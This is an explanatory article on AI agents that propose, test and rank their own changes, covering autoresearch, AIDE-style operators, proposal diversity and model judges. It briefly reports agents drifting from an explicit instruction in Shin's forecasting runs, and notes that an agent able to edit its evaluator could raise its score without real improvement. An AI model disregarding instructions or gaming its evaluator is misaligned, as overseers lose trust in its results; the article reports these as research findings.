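# Self-improvement loops in AI agents that write, run and rank their own next plans

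## What the loop is and what goes into it

In a self-improvement loop, an AI agent proposes a change, tries it, measures the result and uses that measurement when proposing the next change. The agent can change a computer program, a forecasting method, a recipe for training another AI system or its own code. People often leave these loops running overnight, and a single run can include hundreds of attempts.

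The agent is built around a language model, the same kind of system that chatbots use. The model takes in text and produces text. It cannot run a program or store a file by itself, so engineers surround it with ordinary code called the scaffold, or harness. The scaffold sends the model prompts, runs the commands it writes, stores the history and determines what happens next. If a user asks a chatbot for a faster sorting program, it replies with code that may or may not work. An agent can also save that code to a file, run it, time it, add the timing to the model's next prompt and request a better version.

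A plan, or candidate, is a next step that the agent has proposed but not yet run or accepted, such as an edit to the sorting program. The run is the trial of that plan, and an evaluator turns its outcome into a score, here the number of seconds the program takes. The incumbent is the best version accepted so far, and the next plan builds on it. Suppose the original program takes 9 seconds. The agent's first edit cuts this to 7, so the edited program becomes the incumbent. A second edit takes 8 seconds, which is faster than the original but slower than the incumbent, so the scaffold discards it and the third edit starts from the 7-second program.

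### One step in symbols

A single step fits on one line:

xᵢ = a(x₀, s₀, x₁, s₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, sᵢ₋₁)

Here i counts the attempts, x₀ is the starting version, xᵢ is the candidate that the agent produces at attempt i, and sᵢ is the score of xᵢ. The agent a, which is the language model and its scaffold together, takes the earlier candidates with their scores and returns a new candidate. The evaluator e then scores the new candidate, sᵢ = e(xᵢ), and the loop adds the candidate and its score to the history. For the sorting program, the third edit is x₃ = a(x₀, 9, x₁, 7, x₂, 8).

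A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same history can lead to different candidates. If the history is too long for the prompt, the scaffold passes on a selection or a summary. The formula also doesn't specify which earlier version the new one builds on. Under the simplest rule, candidate xᵢ replaces the incumbent only if it scores better. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Minchul Shin, 2026) presents the loop with this rule as a short algorithm, adding a fixed budget of attempts and a log of every one. Other loops keep a tree or population of candidates to build on.

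### Karpathy's autoresearch

The smallest complete example is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI and later head of AI at Tesla, released in March 2026. In autoresearch, a coding agent works on training a small language model on a single graphics processor. A large commercial model, such as Claude, writes the plans for training the small one, which starts from scratch at every attempt.

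Three files matter in the design of *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026). A person writes program.md, a page of plain-language instructions for the agent. The agent edits only train.py, which contains the small model's architecture and training procedure. Neither of them changes prepare.py, which contains the data preparation and evaluation. In the notation above, the coding agent with its instructions is a, each version of train.py is an x, and the evaluation code in prepare.py is e. This separation protects the score, because an agent that could edit e could raise it without training a better model.

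Every training run lasts exactly five minutes, which allows about 12 attempts an hour and about 100 in a night. The limit makes attempts comparable whatever the agent has changed. A bigger model, for instance, completes fewer training steps in five minutes, so it does better only if its size makes up for the lost steps. The drawback, as Karpathy notes, is that results from different machines cannot be compared, since a faster processor fits more training into the same time.

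The score is validation bits per byte, a measure of how badly the small model predicts text outside its training data. Lower is better. A language model handles text in tokens, which are chunks of a few characters, and at each point it gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. Engineers usually average this loss over tokens, but the average shifts when the vocabulary of tokens changes, even if the model predicts no better. *Loss evaluation*, a documentation page for nanochat, the project from which Karpathy took the training code, sets out a measure without that defect:

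bits per byte = (sum of the losses) / (ln 2 × number of bytes of text)

A byte is roughly one character of English, and dividing by ln 2 converts natural-logarithm units into bits. Suppose one model has an average loss of 3.47 on tokens of five bytes, and another has 2.77 on tokens of four bytes. The two models predict text equally well even though the second has a lower loss per token, because 3.47 / (0.693 × 5) and 2.77 / (0.693 × 4) both come to 1.00. A value of 1 corresponds to a typical probability of one half for each next byte.

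One cycle then goes as follows. The agent looks at the current train.py and at the earlier results, edits the file, and saves the edit in git, a version-control system that can restore any earlier state. It starts the training run. When the run ends, the evaluation code computes bits per byte, and the agent adds a line to a log. If the score has fallen, the edit stays and becomes the new incumbent. If not, git restores the old file. The instructions for an *autoresearch* variant that runs on Apple computers include a sample log, shown here with the descriptions in plainer words:

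| Attempt | Change | Bits per byte | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | none (baseline) | 1.859 | keep |
| x₁ | raise a learning rate, the size of the steps in which training adjusts the model | 1.840 | keep |
| x₂ | use a different activation function inside the network | 1.870 | discard |
| x₃ | double the model's width | none (out of memory) | crash |

After these four rows the incumbent is x₁, and the next edit starts there. The Apple variant's instructions let the agent use some judgment about what to keep. A gain of 0.001 is probably not worth keeping if it adds 20 lines of ugly code, but it is worth keeping if it comes from deleting code. The agent must also never pause to ask whether to continue, because the person may be asleep.

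*Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, by the investor Garry Tan, reprints a chart that Karpathy published of one run with 83 experiments and 15 kept improvements. The list of kept items starts with the unmodified baseline, so there may be only 14 actual changes. Either way, the agent discarded more than four in five attempts. One kept change halved the batch, the amount of text the model processes between two adjustments, so that more adjustments fit into five minutes. Another raised a constant in the encoding of word positions from 10,000 to 50,000. Tan also reports 29 improvements in 276 experiments for a larger version on eight processors.

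Such counts are weak evidence because they treat a tiny gain the same as a large one. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports a later result that is more informative. The agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, it trained 11 percent faster. The benefit was therefore not limited to the small model on which the agent had found them.

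Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years to search automatically for good model designs and settings. AutoML also proposes changes, tests them and keeps the ones that work, but it differs in how it chooses what to try next. According to Kahn, AutoML systems tend to rely on random variation or evolutionary algorithms for this, while Karpathy's agent can read research papers, form a hypothesis and write arbitrary code. Shin makes a similar distinction for statistics between a conventional search, which picks from options the researcher fixed in advance, and an agent's search, which ranges over programs. The critics still have a point about the 83-experiment run, because most of the kept changes on Karpathy's chart are new values for existing settings, which an older tuning method could also have tried.

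The same arrangement can be used for other subjects with little change. Shin gave an agent one editable script for combining 23 professional forecasts of euro-area growth, and a locked evaluator that measured the combined forecast's error. Three independent runs made 661 attempts and kept 149. A program can check mechanically whether the agent has edited a forbidden file, but it can less easily check whether the agent has followed an instruction like Shin's "Do not try to combine with other methods". As the easy gains ran out, all three runs drifted away from the prescribed method, and the best-scoring run ended up ranking the forecasters and correcting for their latest error. Shin had partly invited this by also encouraging more radical approaches when ideas ran short.

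### What a loop can improve

Writers use the term "self-improvement" for loops that improve quite different things. The most modest loops improve only the work product. For example, an agent that repairs an online shop's software writes a fix, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. The shop now works better, but the agent approaches its next task exactly as it approached this one. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) count a revised piece of work, even one that people keep and use, as an improvement of the agent only if something reusable in the agent has also changed.

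The loop can make longer-lasting improvements by changing the agent's notes and code. After the repair, the scaffold might store a note that payment faults usually come from the currency module, or the agent might write itself a better tool for searching files. The language model stays the same, but the agent starts next week's task with the note in its prompt and the tool available.

A loop can also change the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how the model responds to a prompt. In the example, engineers or an automatic process would collect records of successful repairs and train the model further on them, so the agent could use the new skill without a note. Changes to the scaffold and to the weights both last. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), scaffold changes are typically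 faster and easier to undo, while weight changes are slower but consolidate what the agent has learned across many tasks.

Autoresearch changes the weights of a small language model, which is the work product. The large model that writes the plans is the same after 700 experiments as it was before the first. Autoresearch is therefore not the deepest kind of self-improvement under this scheme, though the weight changes can make it look that way. Only the log carries anything forward, and it concerns this one task.

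### Closed loops and recursive self-improvement

A loop is closed when it runs from proposal to score and back to proposal without a person in between. Autoresearch does this when it runs overnight. Recursive self-improvement requires more than a closed loop, but authors disagree about how much more.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a usable test: does a change that the system keeps alter how it produces the next improvement? In the notation of this section, the question is whether a stays fixed. Autoresearch has one a for the whole run, and only the x's change. In a recursive loop the agent needs an index of its own,

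xᵢ = aᵢ(x₀, s₀, …, xᵢ₋₁, sᵢ₋₁),

because an accepted change can turn aᵢ into a different agent aᵢ₊₁, which then writes the next plan. Kahn gives much the same reason for saying that Karpathy's experiment was not quite recursive self-improvement: the agent was adjusting a different and much simpler model, and its own training stayed as it was.

The harder question is whether aᵢ₊₁ must also be better at making improvements. Liu and colleagues separate the agent from the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. A fixed improver can produce a long series of stronger agents without getting any better at improving them. If it raises a coding agent's success rate from 20 to 50 percent, the agent has become better at coding, but someone would have to measure separately whether the new agent finds better changes than the old one did. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026),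 in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, likewise hold that repeated optimization is not enough to establish recursive improvement. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) uses the term more loosely, applying it to a setup in which one agent runs an outer loop that improves a second agent, which does the research in an inner loop.

The answer also depends on what counts as the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws on the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that sufficiently capable machines could help design more capable successors. On this reading, no single program has to rewrite itself. People, agents, automatic evaluators and computing infrastructure can carry out the process together, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. If a laboratory used autoresearch to find better training methods, trained its next large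 model with them and then let that model run autoresearch, the laboratory as a whole would contain a recursive process, although autoresearch on its own does not. Karpathy expects all the leading laboratories to adopt such loops. Heavier use of AI in research would still not prove that the process is recursive, since it might speed up the work without adding to the capacity for further improvement with each cycle.

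### From proof to testing

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is much older than language models. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO could modify its own rules of thumb and try them out. Ren and colleagues report that its success depended heavily on its user, who acted as the evaluator by interpreting the output and weeding out unproductive rules by hand.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) removes the person from the loop by requiring a proof that each rewrite is worth making. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows of its environment, and its utility, which is normally the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher works through pairs of possible rewrites and proofs until it finds a proof that making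 a rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. The machine then makes that rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone includes the option of searching on and finding something better later, so a rewrite that passes is the best available relative to the axioms and the machine's resources, not just a local improvement. The weakness of requiring a proof is that the machine must pass over some useful rewrites however long it searches, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. A real machine must also pass over rewrites whose proofs it cannot find in the time and memory it has.

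Language models brought a more practical line of work. ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, has the model alternate between writing out its reasoning and choosing an action, such as a search query. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the prompt, so the model can use it in its next step of reasoning. Reflexion, introduced by Noah Shinn and colleagues in 2023, extends this cycle across whole attempts. After a failure, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and the scaffold adds it to the prompt for the next attempt. The model's weights do not change. In terms of the formula, Reflexion adds a written diagnosis to the candidates and scores that *a* receives.

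Neither method needs a proof that the next attempt will go better. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that edits its own code, takes the same approach to Schmidhuber's problem. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes the system as checking its self-modifications by experiment and keeping an archive of varied agents from which later versions can descend. Testing makes it possible to accept changes about which nobody could prove anything useful. For example, no practical set of axioms predicts how a smaller batch will affect a language model's loss, but a five-minute training run measures it. Testing can't guarantee an improvement, because a test covers only the cases in it, and a change can pass by luck or because the evaluator has a gap.

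## How the agent writes candidate plans

Testing can find an improvement only among the changes the model proposes. To get a proposal, the scaffold sends the model a prompt with a fixed structure, and the reply should follow a fixed format.

The prompt usually contains the task, the program to work on and some account of earlier attempts. In the previous section's formula, the agent received the whole history. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe an agent for machine-learning competitions that narrows this to

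xᵢ = f(x_b, Σ(x₀, s₀, …, xᵢ₋₁, sᵢ₋₁))

Here x_b is the earlier program the scaffold chose to build on, Σ is a summary of the history, and f is the request to the model. The summary contains scores, settings and debugging hints instead of full logs. AIDE also adds a preview of the data, such as the number of rows and the column names.

### Draft, debug and improve

AIDE uses three operators, each a fixed type of request with its own prompt. For example, the task might be to predict hourly bicycle hires from the date and the weather.

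The draft operator prompts the model to write a solution from scratch. *DrugSAGE* (2026) includes such a prompt, adapted for drug discovery from AIRA-dojo, a later agent with similar operators. The prompt asks for exactly one promising approach in a single Python program and specifies the time limit, the data splits and the line in which the program must print its score. In the bicycle example, the model might write a program that trains a collection of decision trees on the hour, the weekday and the temperature.

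Suppose this program crashes because it reads the date as text. The debug operator sends the model the program and the error message, with an instruction to fix the error but keep the overall approach. The model changes the program to convert the dates into numbers, and it now runs with a validation error of 0.50. AIDE limits the number of repairs in a row so that the agent doesn't spend the whole run on one broken program.

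The improve operator starts from a program that works. In AIDE the model must propose exactly one "atomic" change, so that any difference in the score has one likely cause. For example, the model might suggest training on the logarithm of the number of hires, because the competition scores relative errors. If the error falls to 0.45, the logarithm is probably the reason. If the model had also added humidity as an input, it would take another run to find out which change had helped. But the loop will usually miss two changes that help only in combination.

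Some loops also require the model to explain why a change should work. The format that Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, use for proposals has six fields, filled in here for the bicycle task:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Description | Train on the logarithm of hires |
| Hypothesis | The score penalizes relative errors, and logarithms give quiet and busy hours similar weight |
| Implementation | Apply log(1 + hires) before training and reverse it in the predictions |
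| Type | CODE (the alternative, PARAM, is a new value for an existing setting) |
| Priority | HIGH |
| Risk | LOW |

A judge can assess the hypothesis before the agent uses a training run to test the change. Ji and Ding's agent writes five proposals at each step and is prompted to target different parts of the training process instead of varying one setting. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), the model writes 15. Both loops then run only the proposal that a judge ranks highest.

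Agents that keep an archive of programs can also use operators modelled on biological evolution. In one kind of mutation in *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), the model returns blocks that each specify a passage of code and its replacement. For a crossover, the scaffold draws a second program from the archive and prompts the model to combine it with the first. In the bicycle example, the scaffold could supply one program that uses logarithms and another that makes better use of the weather.

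The operators may matter more than the rule for choosing where to apply them. *ScienceFlow* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which advanced search policies helped only slightly as long as the agent kept AIDE's operators.

### How proposals change over a run

Proposals tend to become less useful as a run goes on. Detailed figures come from the public logs of AutoSOTA, a system that takes a published machine-learning paper and its code and tries to beat the paper's main result. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements on 105 of 125 papers, with an average gain of nearly 10 percent and about five hours of work per paper. The team began testing with 745 papers and dropped those whose software would not install or whose experiments needed more than four hours of GPU time, so the success rate applies to research code that is fairly easy to run.

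Before AutoSOTA changes anything, it writes a library of at least ten ideas and labels each with a type, a priority and a risk. It rejects ideas that break fixed rules, such as the rule against editing the evaluation script.

Ji and Ding found that 70 percent of the changes in these logs improved the score in the first two iterations, but only 43 percent did from the sixth iteration on. The mean gain from a helpful change fell from 3.6 percent to 0.3 percent. If an unhelpful change counts as zero, because the scaffold undoes it, the average attempt improved the score by about 2.5 percent early on (0.70 × 3.6) and 0.13 percent later (0.43 × 0.3), a twentyfold decline. Most of this decline came from smaller gains, which shrank by a factor of 12, while the success rate fell by a factor of only 1.6.

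Much of this would happen even if the model's proposals were equally good throughout. Each accepted change raises the score that the next one has to beat. If six attempts were independent draws from the same distribution, the sixth would be the best only one time in six. AutoSOTA also puts the ideas that look most feasible and promising first in its library. It stops early once the score passes a threshold, so papers with easy gains may be missing from the later iterations.

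Loops also seem to stall while improvements are still possible. Ji and Ding ran two loops with the same model on a forecasting task, each for 100 experiments. After the fiftieth, the ordinary loop cut the error by a further 4.1 percentage points, while the other, which chose among five proposals and consulted similar past attempts, cut it by 17.7. The model could evidently still write useful changes. But asking for more proposals was not enough by itself. On Karpathy's nanochat task, a loop that wrote several proposals and ran the first improved the score by 6.9 percent, compared with 7.1 percent for a loop that wrote only one.

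The logs are not enough to determine how much each cause contributes to the decline. Ji and Ding acknowledge that later decisions may differ from earlier ones in difficulty, in the kind of change involved and in how much room for improvement remains.

### Ideas before and after execution

A proposal can also turn out worse than it looks on paper. In an earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts in natural language processing reviewed research ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent in that study drew on retrieved papers, wrote 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The reviewers rated the agent's ideas more novel than those of human experts.

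Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had people carry the ideas out. They randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea from the earlier study, 19 of them written by experts and 24 by an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent 103 hours each on average, ran the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could adjust experimental details but not the core method. Another 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The mean scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, changed as follows:

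| Measure | Experts' ideas: before → after | Model's ideas: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas on all four measures. Poor execution is an unlikely explanation, because reviewers gave both groups similar marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. It is less clear whose ideas were better in the end. The experts' final lead is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. It becomes significant on most measures when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent. The study tested a 2024 model that never saw the results of its own ideas.

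A follow-up, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), supplied that feedback with a system that turns written ideas into code, runs them and returns the results to the model. In each round the model wrote 50 or 80 ideas. After the first round, part of each batch combined the strengths of ideas that had beaten the baseline, and the rest had to differ from earlier ideas. The split was even at first, and the share of new directions then shrank.

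Within ten rounds, the loop found a training method that raised a small model's accuracy in mathematics from 48.0 to 69.4 percent. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8 percent. On a second task, the loop cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. In a three-round comparison using GPT-5, the loop also did better than drawing the same number of ideas without feedback, so seeing earlier results helped the model write better proposals.

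Of the three models tested, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving as the search went on, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early. The latter two still had room to improve on the training-time task, because the top human entry on the public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes.

### Tuning settings or changing the method

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison that supports the critics of autoresearch, in which the agent's edits behaved like a search over settings and did worse than two classical tuning methods. The paper's own benchmark measures how often agents go beyond that kind of search. An agent gets four hours on one GPU to improve the training algorithm in a research codebase, and each of the ten codebases has a different kind of algorithm. A hidden evaluator then scores the model that results from running the agent's code afresh.

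On the benchmark's scale, 0 represents a model with no information about the task, 0.1 the original code and 1.0 a perfect result. Across 29 combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning effort, the mean score was 0.166. More than two fifths of attempts scored below 0.1, meaning they made the code worse or produced no usable model. The scale makes the results look somewhat worse than they are, because a perfect score on one task would require a language model to predict every token with certainty.

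A separate language model classified the 263 submissions that changed anything. In 141 of them, the agent changed only how the run was carried out, such as its length, its learning rate or which saved version of the model to keep. In the other 122, it changed how the model learns, through the loss, the update rule, the source of supervision or the training data. These 122 scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the other 141. Excluding one task, where some agents reached a perfect score by switching to imitation learning, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128.

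Chi and colleagues caution that stronger systems change the learning procedure more often, so the gap does not show how much such a change helps by itself. Agents also changed the learning procedure more often at higher reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. From the lowest level to the highest, the share of submissions that did so rose from 8 to 64 percent, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

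Results from Si and colleagues' follow-up suggest why an agent might keep tuning settings instead of changing the algorithm. On the training-time task, GPT-5's tuning ideas reached an average loss of 3.254 and its algorithmic ideas 3.894, where lower is better. Yet its best algorithmic idea (3.170) beat its best tuning idea (3.195). The worse average is a reason to avoid algorithmic changes in a loop meant to make a safe gain at every step.

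### Repeated proposals

Ideas can each look original and still resemble one another. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that scoring ideas one at a time cannot reveal that a thousand of them follow a handful of templates. *ResearchGym* (2026) found this pattern in more than 20 runs on continual learning, which means teaching a model new tasks without losing old ones. The agents gave their methods different names, but every method trained a small add-on to the network and penalized changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

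Separate runs can also get stuck in different places. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) mapped the programs from independent runs by how similar their approaches were. The runs used the same model and starting point but stopped improving at very different scores. Within each run, later programs generally stayed near the same region of the map. So a plateau in one run is poor evidence that no further improvement is possible on the task.

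*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) measures variety by sorting proposals into clusters and calculating an effective number of clusters:

exp(H), where H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

and pₖ is the share of proposals in cluster k. If 100 proposals fall evenly into four clusters, the result is 4. If 90 fall into one cluster and 10 into another, it is only about 1.4. In the first 91 trials on one task, a single generalist agent had 39.3 effective clusters, and 10.0 percent of its proposals were near-duplicates. A group of specialists with separate roles had 74.1 effective clusters and no near-duplicates. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents* compares proposals by their vocabulary, however, so it could miss the kind of repetition that ResearchGym found under different names.

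Some of the repetition comes from the model itself. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes a recurring observation that mutations written by language models pull programs toward particular structures. Training on results can make this worse. When Si and colleagues used the measured scores as rewards to train a model that writes ideas, the number of proposals using two simple ideas rose from 51 to 119 of the 128 in a round. The average score rose, but the best score showed no clear upward trend. They also tried penalizing similar ideas, but stopped that trial because it brought no clear gain in the early rounds.

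Other remedies work without retraining. ShinkaEvolve compares each new program with those in its archive, and if it is too similar to one of them, a language model decides whether it is meaningfully different. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) uses a judge to reject duplicate designs before training. In AutoSOTA, if the last three iterations only tuned settings, the next must try a structural idea. The agent then has up to five more iterations to make that idea work before the scaffold returns to the earlier best version. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) suggests requiring an untried mechanism at fixed intervals, though it bases this on a single run.

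Banning every plan that resembles a past failure could rule out plans that work. In one of Ji and Ding's runs, lowering a setting called weight decay from 0.2 to 0.15 did not help, but raising it in three steps to 0.35 did. They also tested a rule that compared two proposals and picked the one less similar to earlier failures. It was right in 52 percent of the pairs it decided, barely better than chance.

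More variety in candidate solutions does not reliably lead to better results. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six agents three times on each of 18 research tasks, all with the same language model. Final improvement had almost no correlation with the number of distinct kinds of solution per attempt (0.01) and a weak positive correlation with distance from the starting code (0.12). OpenEvolve, the agent with the most varied programs, stayed closest to the starting code and finished fourth. Variety may be more useful once progress stalls. A seventh agent, which made one change at a time until its score stopped improving and then explored several branches, reached a mean improvement of 0.208, slightly above the 0.193 reached by the best of the six.

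## How candidate plans are ranked before any is run

An agent can write plans much faster than it can run them. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that one run on MLE-bench, a benchmark of past Kaggle competitions, can take up to nine hours. Even if each run takes only an hour, an agent with one GPU for a day can test just 24 plans, although it could write hundreds. A language model can compare two candidate programs in seconds, so some loops have a judge rank the candidates first, and the scaffold runs only the best one.

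Because none of the new candidates has run yet, the judge reads the task description, the current program, the candidates and sometimes the results of earlier attempts. It can either predict each candidate's score or pick the better of two. Foster and colleagues, who built such a judge at Meta, chose comparisons because in their early trials language models predicted scores unreliably.

### Comparing two plans

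In the bicycle-hire task from the previous section, one candidate plan might train on the logarithm of hires and another might add humidity as an input. The scaffold has the judge choose which will improve the score more. Language models acting as judges tend to favor the option listed first, so the scaffold repeats the comparison with the order reversed. A plan gets a vote if the judge picks it both times. If the judge picks the first option both times, it has chosen a different plan each time, and neither gets a vote.

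Ji and Ding call this rule strict consensus and describe a judge's performance under it with two numbers:

coverage = pairs with a verdict / all pairs

selective accuracy = correct verdicts / pairs with a verdict

Either number can be misleading without the other. A judge that decided only ten easy pairs out of a hundred, and got all ten right, would have a selective accuracy of 100 percent but be useless for the other 90. In Ji and Ding's tests, strict consensus reduced the variation between repeated measurements from 5.1 to 1.7 percentage points, but it doubles the number of calls to the judge and cannot catch a mistake the judge makes in both orders.

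The judge also relies on each candidate's implementation details and its hypothesis about why the change should work. When Ji and Ding removed both, selective accuracy on late decisions fell from 83.5 to 70.2 percent.

### From pairs to a winner

With more than two candidates, the scaffold has to combine several comparisons. Ji and Ding use a round robin, which compares every plan with every other. Five plans form ten pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes 20 calls. The scaffold runs the plan with the most votes. If two plans tie, it prefers the one whose wins the judge reported with higher confidence.

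The number of calls in a round robin grows quickly with the number of plans. Comparing every pair of 15 plans in both orders would take 210 calls. Foster and colleagues instead use a knockout tournament, which needs only 14 comparisons for 15 plans because each one eliminates a plan. However, a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best plan. If the best plan has to win four rounds and the judge is right 67 percent of the time, the plan survives with probability 0.67⁴, or about 20 percent. That is about three times the chance of picking it at random from the 15. The real odds are probably somewhat better, since a judge can tell an excellent plan from a poor one more easily than from a good one.

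Elo ratings, which come from chess, avoid elimination. Every plan has a rating, and the difference between two ratings gives the result that the scaffold expects when plan A meets plan B:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the comparison, the scaffold updates the rating:

new R_A = R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. With K = 32, a plan rated 1200 that beats another plan rated 1200 rises to 1216. If it then beats a plan rated 1400, it gains another 24 points, because its ratings-based chance of winning was only about 26 percent. A plan can recover from an unlucky loss, and new plans can join at any time.

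Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents built on the Gemini model, runs what Google DeepMind (2026) describes as an "idea tournament", repeatedly ranking scientific hypotheses by Elo rating while it brings in new knowledge. Between rounds, other agents criticize and develop the hypotheses. Researchers then tested some of the results in the laboratory. Existing drugs that Co-Scientist had proposed against acute myeloid leukemia inhibited tumor cells in vitro, and its proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis showed activity in lab-grown human liver tissue. The work appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, and the team's position is that a scientist would always be in the loop (Nature Asia, 2026).

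The laboratory results are evidence that the whole process, including the scientists' own choices, can produce hypotheses worth testing. They are weaker evidence for the tournament itself. Measuring its contribution would also require testing hypotheses it ranked low.

*CytoCoScientist* (2026) describes a biology agent that both ranks hypotheses and tests them. A judge compares hypotheses on their fit with the research goal, scientific quality, mechanistic detail, and novelty and testability, and returns a win, a loss or a tie. The four hypotheses with the highest Elo ratings in each round are then tested against patient data. Before testing, the agent checks whether the data can answer the question. The rating thus only sets the order of testing within a round and does not estimate the probability that a hypothesis is true.

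### How well models predict results

The value of a tournament depends on whether the judge can tell good plans from bad ones. Zheng and colleagues tested this on programs that two agents, AIDE and AutoMind, had written for 26 MLE-bench tasks. They removed duplicates, sampled the rest for variety and kept 895 programs. They paired programs for the same task and discarded ambiguous pairs, which left 18,438 comparisons with a known winner.

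The judge saw the task, both programs and a short written report on the data. GPT-5.1 wrote a script that measured basic properties of the dataset, a person checked that the script had run properly, and GPT-5.1 then described the output in the report. A report might include a warning that only 8.5 percent of the examples belong to the positive class, so accuracy would be a poor measure.

DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode picked the better program in 61.5 percent of pairs, and GPT-5.1 did so in 58.8 percent. Always picking the more complex program gave 50.8 percent, close to chance. On a smaller set of pairs, accuracy was 56.7 percent with the code alone, 56.8 percent with a data report that did not match the task, and 61.3 percent with the matching report. The judge therefore used the information about the data and did not just benefit from a longer prompt.

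Even after running both programs, Zheng and colleagues found that the one with the better validation score had the better test score only 72.2 percent of the time, which is 22.2 percentage points better than a coin toss. The judge was 11.5 points better than a coin toss, about half that advantage, and needed only a few seconds to read the programs, whereas a run can take hours.

An agent called ForeAgent also uses this judge. It writes ten candidates, accepts a comparison only if the judge's stated confidence is at least 0.7, and runs the winner. On five scientific tasks with a 12-hour limit, it outperformed AIDE by 6 percent on average, measured by the share of human competitors each agent beat, and reached its peak in about a sixth of the time. These averages come from three runs per task, so they are less reliable than the result on pairs.

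Newer models can also estimate how much an idea will help. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, built a set of 288 ideas on eight MLE-bench tasks. For each task, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to the same mediocre solution and two further changes to each result, then wrote and ran the code. Half of the prompts asked for ideas that would improve the score, and the other half asked for reasonable-looking ideas that would worsen it, so that the set contained enough failures.

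Five models then received the current code, its score, the idea and the exact edit, and predicted the new score. The analysis excluded nineteen ideas because a run failed or a model returned no usable prediction. To combine tasks with different metrics, Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by the standard deviation of all the changes on that task. R² is the share of variation that predictions and results have in common, and the slope is the change in the prediction for each unit of actual change.

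| Model | R² | Slope | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

Prediction accuracy differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. Opus 5.5 reached an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments but only 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold stronger penalty on large weights in the initial classifier, intending to lower the score. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00.

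All five models underestimated large changes. When the actual gain was two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. A sensible forecaster would do this to some extent, because if several ideas look promising and only one will be a big success, the best prediction for each is a moderate gain. But Opus 5.5's most optimistic predictions were somewhat too high. When it predicted a gain of one standard deviation, the actual gain averaged about 0.8 (R² divided by the slope in the table, or 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80).

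A loop often uses the same model to write and judge ideas, which would be a problem if models favored their own. Earlier studies found that model judges rate their own outputs higher. Bansal and colleagues compared each model's optimism about its own ideas with other models' optimism about them. The average difference was 0.01 standard deviations (95 percent interval −0.06 to 0.08). The judges in this test predicted a measurable result, which depends less on taste than grading an essay does.

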